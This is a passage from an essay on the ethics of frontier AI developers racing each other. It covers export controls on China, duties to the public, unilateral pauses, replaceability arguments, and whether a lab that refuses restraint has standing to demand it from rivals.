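The same reasoning appears on a larger scale in arguments about China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. These controls hold back Chinese developers but not American ones, so anyone who defends them has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

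Part of the explanation is that a government that has the most powerful AI and need not answer to voters, courts or a free press could use it against its own people and other countries. Another part concerns time. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period delays developers by about two months. If American developers were six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could adopt the waiting period alone and still lead by about four months, but a two-month lead would disappear. Export controls that preserve the lead therefore make it easier for American companies to slow down. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, accepts that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

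A country is also usually free to decide what it sells. But Lee notes that in the nuclear case the government is usually stopping a private company from selling rather than declining to sell its own goods, and the same is true of chips.

The political argument has a long history in debates about nuclear weapons. Bass traces it to Immanuel Kant, who thought that citizens would hesitate to approve wars they would have to fight and pay for. Democratic leaders have often lost power after disastrous wars. But Bass argues that nuclear weapons remove much of this advantage. A leader may have to decide within minutes whether to launch, which leaves no time for public debate, so even democracies leave the decision to one powerful executive.

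AI companies pose a similar problem, because American voters do not choose the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic and cannot see what the companies are training. A developer can claim the advantages of democracy only to the extent that legislatures and courts control what it does. A law of the kind Amodei proposes would strengthen that claim, but a company weakens it by resisting all regulation on the grounds that China must not win.

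Doyle gives another reason for caution when he suggests that Western fears about nuclear proliferation depend on assumptions about which governments and peoples can be trusted, so that a German bomb might worry Americans less than an Iranian one. Such assumptions may be correct. But if the reason for an exception is democratic accountability, the exception should cover French, Indian and South Korean developers as well as American ones, and it should not cover an American government that escaped the control of its courts and voters. A policy meant simply to keep American companies ahead of everyone would fail the first condition by excluding developers in other democracies.

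Verification is the weakest point, because the country that benefits also decides who may buy the chips. For the exception to lapse, Washington would also have to say what China could do to end the controls, such as accepting inspections of its largest data centres. Without such a condition, Chinese officials could make the same complaint that non-nuclear states make about Article VI. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkish views have already hampered international cooperation. He also thinks the company has accelerated China's progress, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice known as distillation. If he is right, pushing the frontier forward is a poor way to keep a lead.

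Even a sound argument for staying ahead of China cannot justify one American lab's demand that the others slow down while it races China on their behalf, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic could all make the same argument from the same facts. The argument might justify a looser limit for all of them, or one that tightens if China agrees to a limit too.

### The developer that is far behind

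A developer with a weak model can argue that the model adds little risk because the world already has to cope with better ones. On this view, the limit should apply only to the leading developers.

This can be a good reason, and a limit can include it without granting anybody an exemption. If nobody may train a model above a certain level of capability, a developer well below that level can carry on until it gets there. This claim passes the test more easily than any other claim to be an exception, because every small developer can use it, outside evaluators can test the models, and the freedom ends automatically at the threshold. How much of the cost a poorer developer should bear once it gets there is a separate matter.

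The claim fails when the developer is not as far behind as it says. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic described GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as nearly matching Mythos at using software flaws to break into systems. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models only eight months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising how close its Chinese rivals are, since this supports its case for export controls. But if it is right, a developer that was behind in the spring could be a serious danger by the autumn. An exemption would need frequent retesting, and it would have to depend on particular abilities, because a model can be mediocre at most things and still be very good at breaking into computers.

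A model's danger also depends on its safeguards. Someone who wants help with an attack may prefer a poorly guarded model that is good enough to a better one that refuses. A developer that is behind on capability and further behind on safeguards may therefore add more risk than the leader does. Being behind excuses it at most from a limit on training, and it still has to protect the public against the model it already has.

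The rivals will also want to know what the developer intends to do when it catches up. If A and B stop at a threshold and C trains up to it and stops there too, C has kept the same rule as they have. If C plans to go past the threshold while they wait, it can't claim an exception for being behind, which only justified stopping later than they did.

Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter looks somewhat better in this light. The proposed ceiling would have hardly restricted xAI at first, but would have bound the company once its models reached the level of GPT-4, so the rule was fair in form.

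## The duty not to endanger the public, whatever rivals do

An arrangement can be fair to every developer and still wrong the public. Suppose labs A, B and C agree that none of them will hold back. Nobody free-rides or asks for an exception, so none of the labs has a complaint against the others, but the people an accident would kill have a complaint against all three.

Some critics of AI companies therefore hold that each developer owes the public a duty not to expose it to grave risk, and that this duty still holds when other developers break theirs. They regard fairness among rivals as the wrong thing to argue about. On this view, Lab C would do wrong by training a dangerous model even if A and B had never restrained themselves.

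In the invented example used to discuss fair play, A and B believed that each lab that holds back lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, each lab that holds back prevents about 80 million deaths in expectation. On these assumptions, that is true whether or not the other labs hold back.

### Stopping unilaterally

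The essayist Scott Alexander, who argues against this position, named it SURA, for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that take the danger seriously must stop "regardless of whether they expect race dynamics to continue in their absence". SURA also holds that their employees should quit, even those who work on safety, and that countries that see the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others to race on. Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

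Häggström, who wants developers to delay catastrophe unconditionally, sides with SURA. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading Amodei's November essay, he decided that 85 was a more accurate figure than 50. If six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before the company loses the ability to stop its AI, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström would normally thank anyone who gave him three more months of life, but he doesn't thank Amodei, because Amodei could abandon the project instead.

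Soares is less sure what a developer must do, beyond trying to change the circumstances that seem to require it to build the technology. He attacks the excuse that AI companies cannot stop the race but can "race more safely than the competition", and he asks whether it matters morally that they earn billions of dollars along the way. He also thinks that Amodei avoids the subject. Soares writes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei started talking about Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee featured in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

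*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Soares, Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl, condemns Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A man who races another driver through a village is reckless even if he hits nobody, and the fact that the other driver is also speeding doesn't excuse him.

The critics also raise the question of consent, but they apply it to the public. Nozick asked whether someone had agreed to share the burdens of a scheme. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) reports a complaint by the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence.

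The objection cannot rest on risk alone, because people endanger others all the time. Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the examples of driving to work and passing on flu. But drivers mostly run the same small risk that they impose, under traffic laws that voters can change, and they usually carry insurance. AI developers collect a large share of the profits from a risk that everyone bears, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction. Decker is right that the size of the risk matters. Zuckerberg thinks the danger is small, so he could accept the duty and say that Meta is not breaking it, but developers who warn of catastrophe can't use that defense.

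### "Someone worse will do it"

The usual reply is that a careful developer who stopped would only make way for a careless one. Alexander prefers a global pause and thinks people should work for it, but he thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he argues, much of the remaining hope lies with careful companies that are ahead, and persuading them to stop would lose that hope. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best plan but an unlikely one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He does not accept that calls to stop would have the effect Alexander fears. He thinks extreme calls could do harm, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help even if no pause happens.

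The reply can mean several things. Suppose lab C's next model carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and compare what a rival, D, might do:

| What D does | Risk if C goes on | Risk if C stops | Effect of C's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with a 3 percent risk either way | 4.9% | 3% | Adds to the risk |
| Trains an equally risky model only if C stops | 2% | 2% | Replaces D's contribution |
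| Trains a model with a 3 percent risk only if C stops | 2% | 3% | Reduces the risk |

The 4.9 percent assumes that the two models are independent dangers, so that the chance of escaping both is 0.98 × 0.97.

People who use this defence often point out that rivals are already training as fast as they can. That fact alone fits the first row, where C makes matters worse. To show that C reduces the risk, they have to show that D would hold off while C continues, or that C can use its lead to make D safer, as Amodei hopes to do with his race to the top.

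Replacement is also uncertain. Let *r* be the risk from C's model, *w* the risk from its replacement and *q* the probability that a replacement appears. Stopping lowers the risk whenever *q* is less than *r*/*w*. If *r* is 2 percent and *w* is 3 percent, C should stop unless a replacement is more than about 67 percent likely. If *w* is only 2.2 percent, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. A developer that thinks it is only slightly safer than its rivals therefore has to be almost certain that one of them would replace it before it can justify continuing on these grounds.

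Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises people who compare themselves only with whoever would otherwise have their job, because each replacement leaves another job to fill. If a researcher leaves Anthropic and the company hires someone from Google, Google has lost a researcher. MacAskill (2014) also discusses replaceability, but limits his argument to what people have most altruistic reason to do, not what they are obliged to do. So even a correct calculation of replaceability may not settle whether a developer has a right to impose the risk.

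### Glover's weapons scientist

Politicians have defended arms sales to oppressive regimes in much the same way. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, as an example. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover remarked that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, so the defence would excuse almost anything. Yet he thought the defence was hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes.

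Glover first considered acts that make only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch, the same as the week before. Likewise, a developer that adds a little to a large risk should not count its share as zero.

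This reasoning does not cover all-or-nothing outcomes. An extra vote makes no difference to a candidate who has already won, and C would likewise make no difference by building an uncontrollable AI if D were certain to build one first. But nobody knows which lab would be first, so C's work can still raise the probability of disaster.

Glover did not think that asking "What if everyone did the same?" refuted the scientist. The full description of what the scientist is doing is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and it would do no extra harm if everyone in that position did so. If the description leaves out what other people will do, following the test can be disastrous. A state might give up its weapons because the world would be better if all states did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

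In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses a similar test against Alexander. He says people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did likewise. He compares Alexander's plan, in which careful companies extend their lead and then use it to make AI safe, with an openly domineering version from an American entrepreneur. Both plans rest on the idea that "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. Glover's criticism of the test is weaker here, because Buterin need not imagine a world where others reason this way. Rival developers can already do so, and each one that speeds up gives the rest a reason to speed up too. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects like this spirals, gives a run on a currency as an example, and thinks consequentialists must count them.

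Glover's main answer to the scientist also concerns side effects. Taking the job makes weapons research more respectable among the scientist's colleagues. If he refuses on principle, he may turn some of them against it, whereas a disappointed rival for the job would only have grumbled about the lack of posts. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects may not outweigh the needs of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. A refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would matter much more. Frontier developers are closer to Russell, since there are few of them and people notice what they do.

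Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that arms sales can harm a regime's victims through what they express, even if the regime would have got its weapons elsewhere. A company known for its caution may cause a similar harm by building dangerous AI, even if a careless rival would build it anyway. The public may take the cautious company's participation, but not the rival's, as a sign that the risk is acceptable.

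### When a developer really does reduce the risk

The harder case is a developer that would make everyone safer by continuing. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a similar British argument, that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible and "even laudable". Glover approached the problem through an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a visitor to a small South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the visitor shoots one captive himself, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should, because what a person does matters as well as what happens.

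Glover links this to the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may have to let lies come into the world but should not help them do so. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it can lead them to protect their own virtue even when this harms others. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner denies that a wrong can come into the world through someone who makes no difference to it.

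If C reduces the risk to everyone, the people it endangers have good reason to want it to continue, as the nineteen captives would want the visitor to accept. This seriously limits the complaint against C. But the visitor can see the soldiers' guns, gains nothing by shooting and did not help arrange the execution. A developer, by contrast, relies on its own forecast, stands to make a fortune by acting on it, and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It therefore needs much better evidence than its own opinion that it is the safer company.

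In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander offers other comparisons. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with the example of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

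The better comparison depends on the danger. If a rival might use powerful AI to dominate other people, a second AI in better hands could deter that rival, as a nuclear arsenal might. If the danger is that developers might lose control of their AI, building a second one has no deterrent effect and may create another chance of an accident.

### A developer with everything to lose

A company that stops frontier training alone may lose its investors, its best researchers and eventually its customers. Hobbes would not require people to ruin themselves by keeping rules that others ignored, but he was thinking of people whose lives were in danger, not companies facing bankruptcy. The prospect of financial ruin is a better excuse for failing to help people than for endangering them. A chemical firm that can stay solvent only by poisoning a town's water has to close, even if another firm is poisoning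 the same water.

The firm's duty to close is harder to explain if the town would be just as sick afterwards. Häggström's principle, as he words it, concerns chances to delay or avoid destruction, so it would not apply to a developer that knew stopping would do neither. Solzhenitsyn's principle would still require that developer to stop, while Glover would let it continue if the side effects did not count against continuing. But no actual developer knows that stopping would achieve nothing, and most can do something less drastic than closing.

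In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a pause that one lab starts alone and ends if nobody follows. The lab would stop frontier training, and perhaps smaller experiments meant to improve capabilities. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment work and products instead of dismissing them. It could keep selling its existing models, so it would risk part of its lead rather than the whole business. Irving doubts that a conditional promise is easier to obtain. A company that promised to stop when others do would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about them, and he thinks companies tend not to do that.

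An unconditional duty would not allow the lab to resume just because its rivals had carried on. Still, the trial pause would provide some evidence about whether stopping changes anything. A developer that has neither tried such a pause nor pressed hard for a joint one has a weak case for saying it had no choice.

### No thanks for doing one's duty

If labs A and B keep to a fair limit and lab C trains past it, C generally violates both the principle of fair play and its duty to the public. If none of them holds back, C is not unfair to A and B, because it exploits no one's sacrifice, but all three labs still endanger the public.

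They also differ over what A and B deserve. Under fair play, the 4 that each gives up is a contribution that entitles them to one from C. If A and B already owed their restraint to the public, C owes them nothing for it, just as drunk drivers don't owe a share of the fare to a motorist who takes a taxi home after drinking.

A and B may still have their own complaint against C. Honest taxpayers owe their taxes but can still object to evaders, especially if evasion raises their own bills. Glover agrees that free-riding is unfair when it adds to other people's burdens. Someone who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the others push harder, but someone who stays at home in a safe election does not make it harder for anyone else to vote, so Glover sees nothing unfair in staying at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness think it matters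 even when nobody bears an extra burden. C's refusal could also be unfair by Glover's narrower standard if A and B lose customers to C or have to do more to achieve the same safety.

But A and B could not respond by dropping their own safeguards, because they owe those safeguards to the public, which has broken no agreement. C's refusal might release them if they owed restraint only to C. Similarly, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not let states answer a breach by suspending the protections that humanitarian treaties give people.

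## Whether a developer that refuses may demand restraint from others

Labs A and B owe the public their safeguards whatever lab C does. Suppose the chief executive of C, which trains past the limit itself, announces that A's next model is too dangerous and that A must stop. This raises the questions of whether C is right about the model, whether C is entitled to make the demand, and whether A has to comply.

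The answers can differ. C may have good evidence that A's model breaks into other companies' computers, and A may still reply that C in particular is in no position to complain. A may have to stop anyway, for the sake of the people its model endangers. Philosophers use "standing" to mean C's entitlement to blame A or demand something of it, which is separate from whether what C says is true.

People often confuse whether someone is a hypocrite with whether they are right, as O'Brien and Whelan (2022) point out in *Hypocrisy in Politics*. When students at Oxford campaigned to remove a statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes, some of their opponents argued as if the statue should stay because campaigners had taken money from the Rhodes Trust. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses American AI companies of calling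 for a slowdown while they accelerate on computing power, new models and share listings. Even if the whole charge is true, it doesn't show whether a slowdown would make anyone safer.

C's conduct can still be evidence about its claim. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, argue that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority. If C says that a kind of training could kill everyone but continues to use it, listeners may doubt that C believes this. Their doubt matters when they have to take C's word for the danger, but much less when C publishes tests that others can repeat.

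### Two replies to a critic

*Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, was one of the first papers on standing. It starts from a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn Palestinian terrorists, which is a different question from whether they deserved condemnation.

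Someone accused of wrongdoing can deny the act, justify or excuse it, or challenge the critic's right to condemn it. Cohen distinguished two versions of this challenge. The first is "Look who's talking", as when Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed last night's club meeting and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed two the week before. The second is "You're involved in it yourself", which applies when the critic ordered the act, asked for it, supplied the means or left no reasonable alternative. For example, a Nazi officer can't condemn a soldier for obeying the officer's own command.

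Rival AI developers could use both replies. If C trains past the limit and condemns A for doing the same, A can answer "Look who's talking". If C also sold A the chips, A can add that C is involved in the violation it condemns. If Anthropic ever condemned OpenAI for hurrying, OpenAI could make this second kind of reply by citing Mowshowitz's argument that Anthropic induces its rivals to race.

A later article, *Did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel’s condemnation of terrorism?*, argues that Cohen himself had no standing to voice his criticism, because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger. People can keep disputing one another's standing in this way without returning to the original subject.

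### Equality between the critic and the target

Cohen's replies are familiar, but it takes some work to explain why a critic's own record should matter. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), starts from everyone's interest in avoiding moral criticism. He argues that people who blame a wrongdoer treat that person as having lost their protection from criticism, and owe it to that person to give up their own protection for wrongs of the same kind. Hypocrites keep their own protection, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's.

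Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree that equality is at stake but think Wallace's explanation covers only blame that affects its target, and not silent resentment. They use the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on a law school entrance exam. Jeff reproaches Kate and she asks who he is to blame her. On their account, Jeff is a hypocrite if he is himself to blame for cheating and is ready to blame others for it but not himself, with no justifiable reason for the difference. That last condition leaves room for a developer whose case really is exceptional. They then argue as follows:

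1. A hypocrite about some rule is unjustifiably readier to blame others than herself for breaking it.
2. She thereby rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality where that rule is concerned.
3. Morality is impartial because persons are equal, so she rejects their equality too.
4. The equality of persons is what gives anyone the right to blame others.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits it, unless the right is inalienable.

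They compare the hypocrite to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. The exception for inalienable rights matters here because equality presumably also gives people the right not to be harmed, and nobody thinks a hypocrite about violence may be beaten up. So even if C's staff forfeit their right to blame A for endangering everyone, they keep their claim not to die in an accident A causes.

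On Fritz and Miller's account, weakness of will doesn't take away a person's standing to blame others, but bias does. Nina believes lying is wrong and feels awful each time she lies, but keeps doing it. She may still blame other liars because she is equally ready to blame herself. Olivia blames herself and everyone else for lying except Paige, with whom she is infatuated, so on their view she loses her standing to blame liars. By the same reasoning, a developer that denounces one rival's haste but overlooks the same haste in a business partner is badly placed to denounce anyone for it.

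These philosophers write about resentment and guilt, which executives feel but companies don't. A company can still treat its own breaches as it wants others to treat theirs, by reporting them, calling them wrong and accepting the same penalty.

### Commitment to the value

In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), Patrick Todd argues that the hypocrite lacks something simpler, a commitment to the values that condemn the wrongdoing. On his account, people have standing to blame a wrongdoer if and only if they have this commitment, which requires them at least to endorse the values as genuine and have some motivation to act on them.

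He uses this to explain Cohen's second reply. An officer in a Nazi death camp, for example, might secretly oppose the regime and stay in his post to save as many prisoners as he can. To keep up appearances, he has to order someone to check the fence for escapers, and he picks the guard he thinks most likely to let them go. The guard raises the alarm instead. The officer can still condemn the guard, even though he gave the order. So an ordinary officer's lack of concern for the prisoners is what disqualifies him from condemning the guard, and his part in the act is only evidence of that lack of concern.

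The same point applies to a company that joins a dangerous race in order to make it safer, though this does not imply equal guilt. If that aim is sincere, the company's presence in the race does not by itself prevent it from criticising reckless rivals. But the secret opponent does everything he can for the prisoners short of losing his post, and a developer that wants the same defence should be able to show a comparable effort.

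Todd also discusses a gentler case from Matt King. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to a wonderful ice cream shop, then scolds him for ordering a scoop. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong but still can't fairly blame Linus. Todd replies that if Charlie lacks standing, it is because his choice of restaurant showed that he didn't care enough about Linus's diet. Similarly, if a developer releases a powerful model knowing that its rivals will rush to match it, and then complains about the rush, they could reply that the release showed it didn't care enough about preventing one.

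In a later article, Fritz and Miller (2021) sort theories of standing into those based on moral equality and those based on taking norms seriously. The two kinds can lead to different conclusions about a developer that admits its fault but doesn't change. Suppose C's chief executive says every year that the whole industry, including C, is behaving recklessly. If he sincerely blames C as readily as its rivals, he passes Fritz and Miller's test. Todd's test also requires some motivation to do better, and he would show little sign of that after several years of unchanged conduct. Todd's test is more useful for companies because outsiders can observe what a developer does more easily than what its executives are disposed to feel.

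### Bell's case against standing

Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), denies that hypocrites lose the standing to blame. Nobody concludes that arrogant or petty people have no right to blame others, and Bell sees no reason to treat hypocrites differently. Blame can also teach or motivate its target whoever delivers it. And a rule that only the innocent may blame would disqualify almost everyone, since nearly everyone has lied or cheated at some point.

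Fritz and Miller answer the last point easily, because their condition disqualifies only people who exempt themselves. They answer the first point by saying that arrogant critics may apply the same standard to themselves and merely enjoy meeting it. On the value of blame, they say Bell confuses the good an act does with the right to do it.

A sceptic quoted by Todd goes further than Bell and objects only to the hypocrite's failure to blame himself, not to his blaming others. Todd responds with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never blames himself for it. This is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains about someone else's late reply.

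Todd seems right that the complaint adds a new wrong. But Bell is right that a hypocrite's warning can be worth hearing, and that matters more in AI safety. If C discovers that A's model can help people make a biological weapon, C should say so even if its own model can do the same. Fritz and Miller can accept this, because they treat standing as only one consideration in deciding whether blame is appropriate.

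### Experiments on hypocrites

The psychologists Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) suspected that people dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived, since someone who condemns a misdeed implies that they don't commit it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* reports four studies that tested this idea.

In the first study, 619 people read short stories about misdeeds, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating in an exam, and rated one of the characters. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed did more to convince readers that a character behaved well than a direct statement to that effect.

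The next two studies looked at characters who did what they condemned. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a story in which a character illegally downloads music. Participants judged the character more harshly for condemning illegal downloads than for lying about having made any. Finally, the researchers tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody.

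The last result supports the deception theory well, because the honest hypocrite's words and deeds conflict just as much as the ordinary hypocrite's. But the participants were judging individuals in short stories and may be less forgiving of companies with something to sell. Dislike also differs from a loss of standing, and Wallace's complaint about unequal treatment would apply to an honest hypocrite who admitted the fault but refused to accept any blame for it.

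Huppert and colleagues (2023) found in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* that people who openly take a nuanced moral position can suffer more for it than hypocrites do. This may help explain why executives prefer to speak in absolutes.

Amodei disclosed the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days he wants in law, giving both figures in the same essay. Some people were still unforgiving, which suggests that they objected to more than deception. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its title, "I really hope Google crushes them", from a comment under Amodei's post. Comments under a post are a poor sample of public opinion, but greater openness from Anthropic would not resolve this commenter's complaint that "they" have a god complex.

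### Blaming a rival, making a demand and asking for a law

C can press for restraint in several ways, and its own refusal affects each of them differently.

If C says that A was wrong to train a model, C is blaming A for a past act. The theories of hypocrisy apply directly, and C loses its standing to blame A if it did the same and makes an unjustified exception of itself.

When C says that A must stop, it is making a demand, and some demands give the hearer a new reason to act. A neighbour, for example, gains a reason to turn the music down when a tenant asks. O'Brien and Whelan cite Ori Herstein's view that people may set aside these "because I asked" reasons when the speaker lacks standing. A may therefore ignore the fact that C wants it to stop. It can't ignore C's test results on the same grounds, because they would be a reason to stop even if they had arrived anonymously. A also can't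 claim that its conduct is no concern of C's, since an accident could kill C's staff as well.

A demand for restraint can also be unjustified without being hypocritical. C might say openly that it expects to profit from A's restraint and doesn't intend to show any itself. C deceives and blames nobody, but it has no right to A's restraint, because the principle of fair play gives that right only to those who have already held back.

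C can ask for a law that would stop every developer without claiming that A has done wrong or owes C anything. It is asking a government, which may have the authority C lacks, to bind them both. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to this in July, when both endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement as companies, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go further and give the government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which could include Anthropic's own.

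A company that asks for a law is still exempting itself unless the law would restrict it too. Anyone who suspects a disguised exemption can check who falls outside the rule and who escapes its penalties. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue, small training budgets or less capable models. Anthropic would not qualify for any of these exemptions.

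Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting compliance with AI legislation shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted a law to protect itself would probably ask for limits on state laws and a shield from lawsuits. A duty to admit embedded evaluators would still burden Anthropic, which already works with them, less than a rival that has none, but mostly because Anthropic took on that burden earlier.

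### Rich egalitarians and the 60-day wait

A developer that asks for a law but does not yet live by it resembles a rich person who votes for higher taxes on the rich but keeps their money in the meantime. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen asked whether such people could consistently believe in equality and keep their wealth, and he considered several defences they might offer.

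They might say that one person's gift would leave society as unequal as before, though Cohen pointed out that it could make a great difference to whoever received it. Anthropic can't use this defence either, because Amodei claims that a short wait does some good. InfoQ reports his argument that even 14 days would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends. It would also give researchers some time to study the model first.

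Another defence is that equality is the government's job. An egalitarian may hold a principle about how society should arrange its taxes without holding one about what each citizen should give away. This position is consistent but a little too convenient. Someone who wants the government to help poor people presumably cares about them, and should still care when the government fails to act.

The best defence of a developer that refuses is that restraining itself alone would put it behind its rivals. Similarly, a rich person who gives everything away alone falls behind friends and colleagues, and their children may lose opportunities that other children keep. Under a tax, everyone with the same income moves down together. The difference is larger for an AI lab, because much of what it stands to lose is its position relative to its rivals. In the three-lab example, a lab gets −1 if it restrains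 itself alone and 5 under a common rule. Still, the risk of falling behind gives a rich egalitarian a better excuse for not giving everything away than for giving nothing.

On this reasoning, Anthropic can wait 14 days and ask for a law requiring at least 60 without being hypocritical. It proposes a rule that all frontier developers wait together, and waiting a shorter time on its own doesn't break that rule. It would be hypocritical if Amodei blamed OpenAI for not waiting 60 days now but saw nothing wrong with Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

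Critics can still ask why the wait is 14 days. If Anthropic could wait 30 days without losing its place, stopping at 14 would suggest that it cares less about the danger than its essays imply. It has not published a calculation that would settle this. Amodei calls the company's voluntary actions "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his remark that the wait could grow.

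### How a developer can regain its standing

A developer that has lost its standing can regain it. Fritz and Miller think hypocrites do so by coming to judge themselves as they judge others. Todd describes Paul, who leaves his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and is a devoted father by 45. Paul may blame a young man who does the same, but he can't claim not to understand how anyone could. Todd adds that other people's trust returns more slowly. A film critic who praises a terrible film doesn't recover her reputation simply by admitting the mistake.

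The obvious first step for a developer is to admit that it was wrong to train past the limit, not merely that it did so. This admission removes the deception that Jordan and colleagues found people dislike so much, but it does nothing for rivals who object to carrying the developer's share of the burden.

C's demands are stronger if it accepts the same rule from a stated date. If C says that it will observe the limit from 1 March and asks A and B to do the same, it is no longer asking them to keep a rule from which it exempts itself. C must not be able to move the date, because a promise to comply "once we have caught up" lets C choose when its duty starts. C would then have to start complying on that date, much as a party to the Meuse treaty could regain its claim only by ending its own breach.

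Accepting a loss now is the best evidence that a developer means what it says. *Do as I Say, Not as I've Done* (Effron and Miller, 2015) found that people who have suffered for a misdeed seem less hypocritical when they advise others against it. The developer's loss must be real, but it can be smaller than the burden it wants others to accept.

The evidence about Anthropic on this point is mixed. It delayed training its next model, yet its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or liked the prospect of a law that would slow everyone. One morning's share price is weak evidence for either explanation.

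Meta has less to correct, because it has not demanded restraint from others while exempting itself. Musk has endorsed Amodei's essay, but before blaming a rival for moving too fast, he would need to say what SpaceXAI will do about its own speed.

### What the rivals still owe

If C does none of these things and repeats its demand, A may refuse to accept the criticism from C and may refuse to treat its own restraint as something it owes C.

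But A still owes the public its safeguards, and the public still has standing to demand them. Kate's cheating is still wrong even though Jeff can't reproach her for it, and the exam board can still fail her. Cohen likewise argued that the officer has no standing to condemn the soldier for obeying, but that third parties do. If A silences C by calling it a hypocrite, A's own employees, an outside evaluator or anyone living near a hospital that A's model might attack can repeat what C said.

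## What one developer's refusal does to the rest

A developer free-rides only if it benefits from other developers' restraint. Lab C does benefit in the three-lab example, where it gets 6 by refusing while A and B hold back. But the example assumes that each lab's restraint makes everyone safer by the same amount, whatever the other labs do, and that C takes no customers from A and B by refusing. Changing either assumption changes what C gets from refusing and what A and B can accuse it of.

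### Wasted restraint and lost customers

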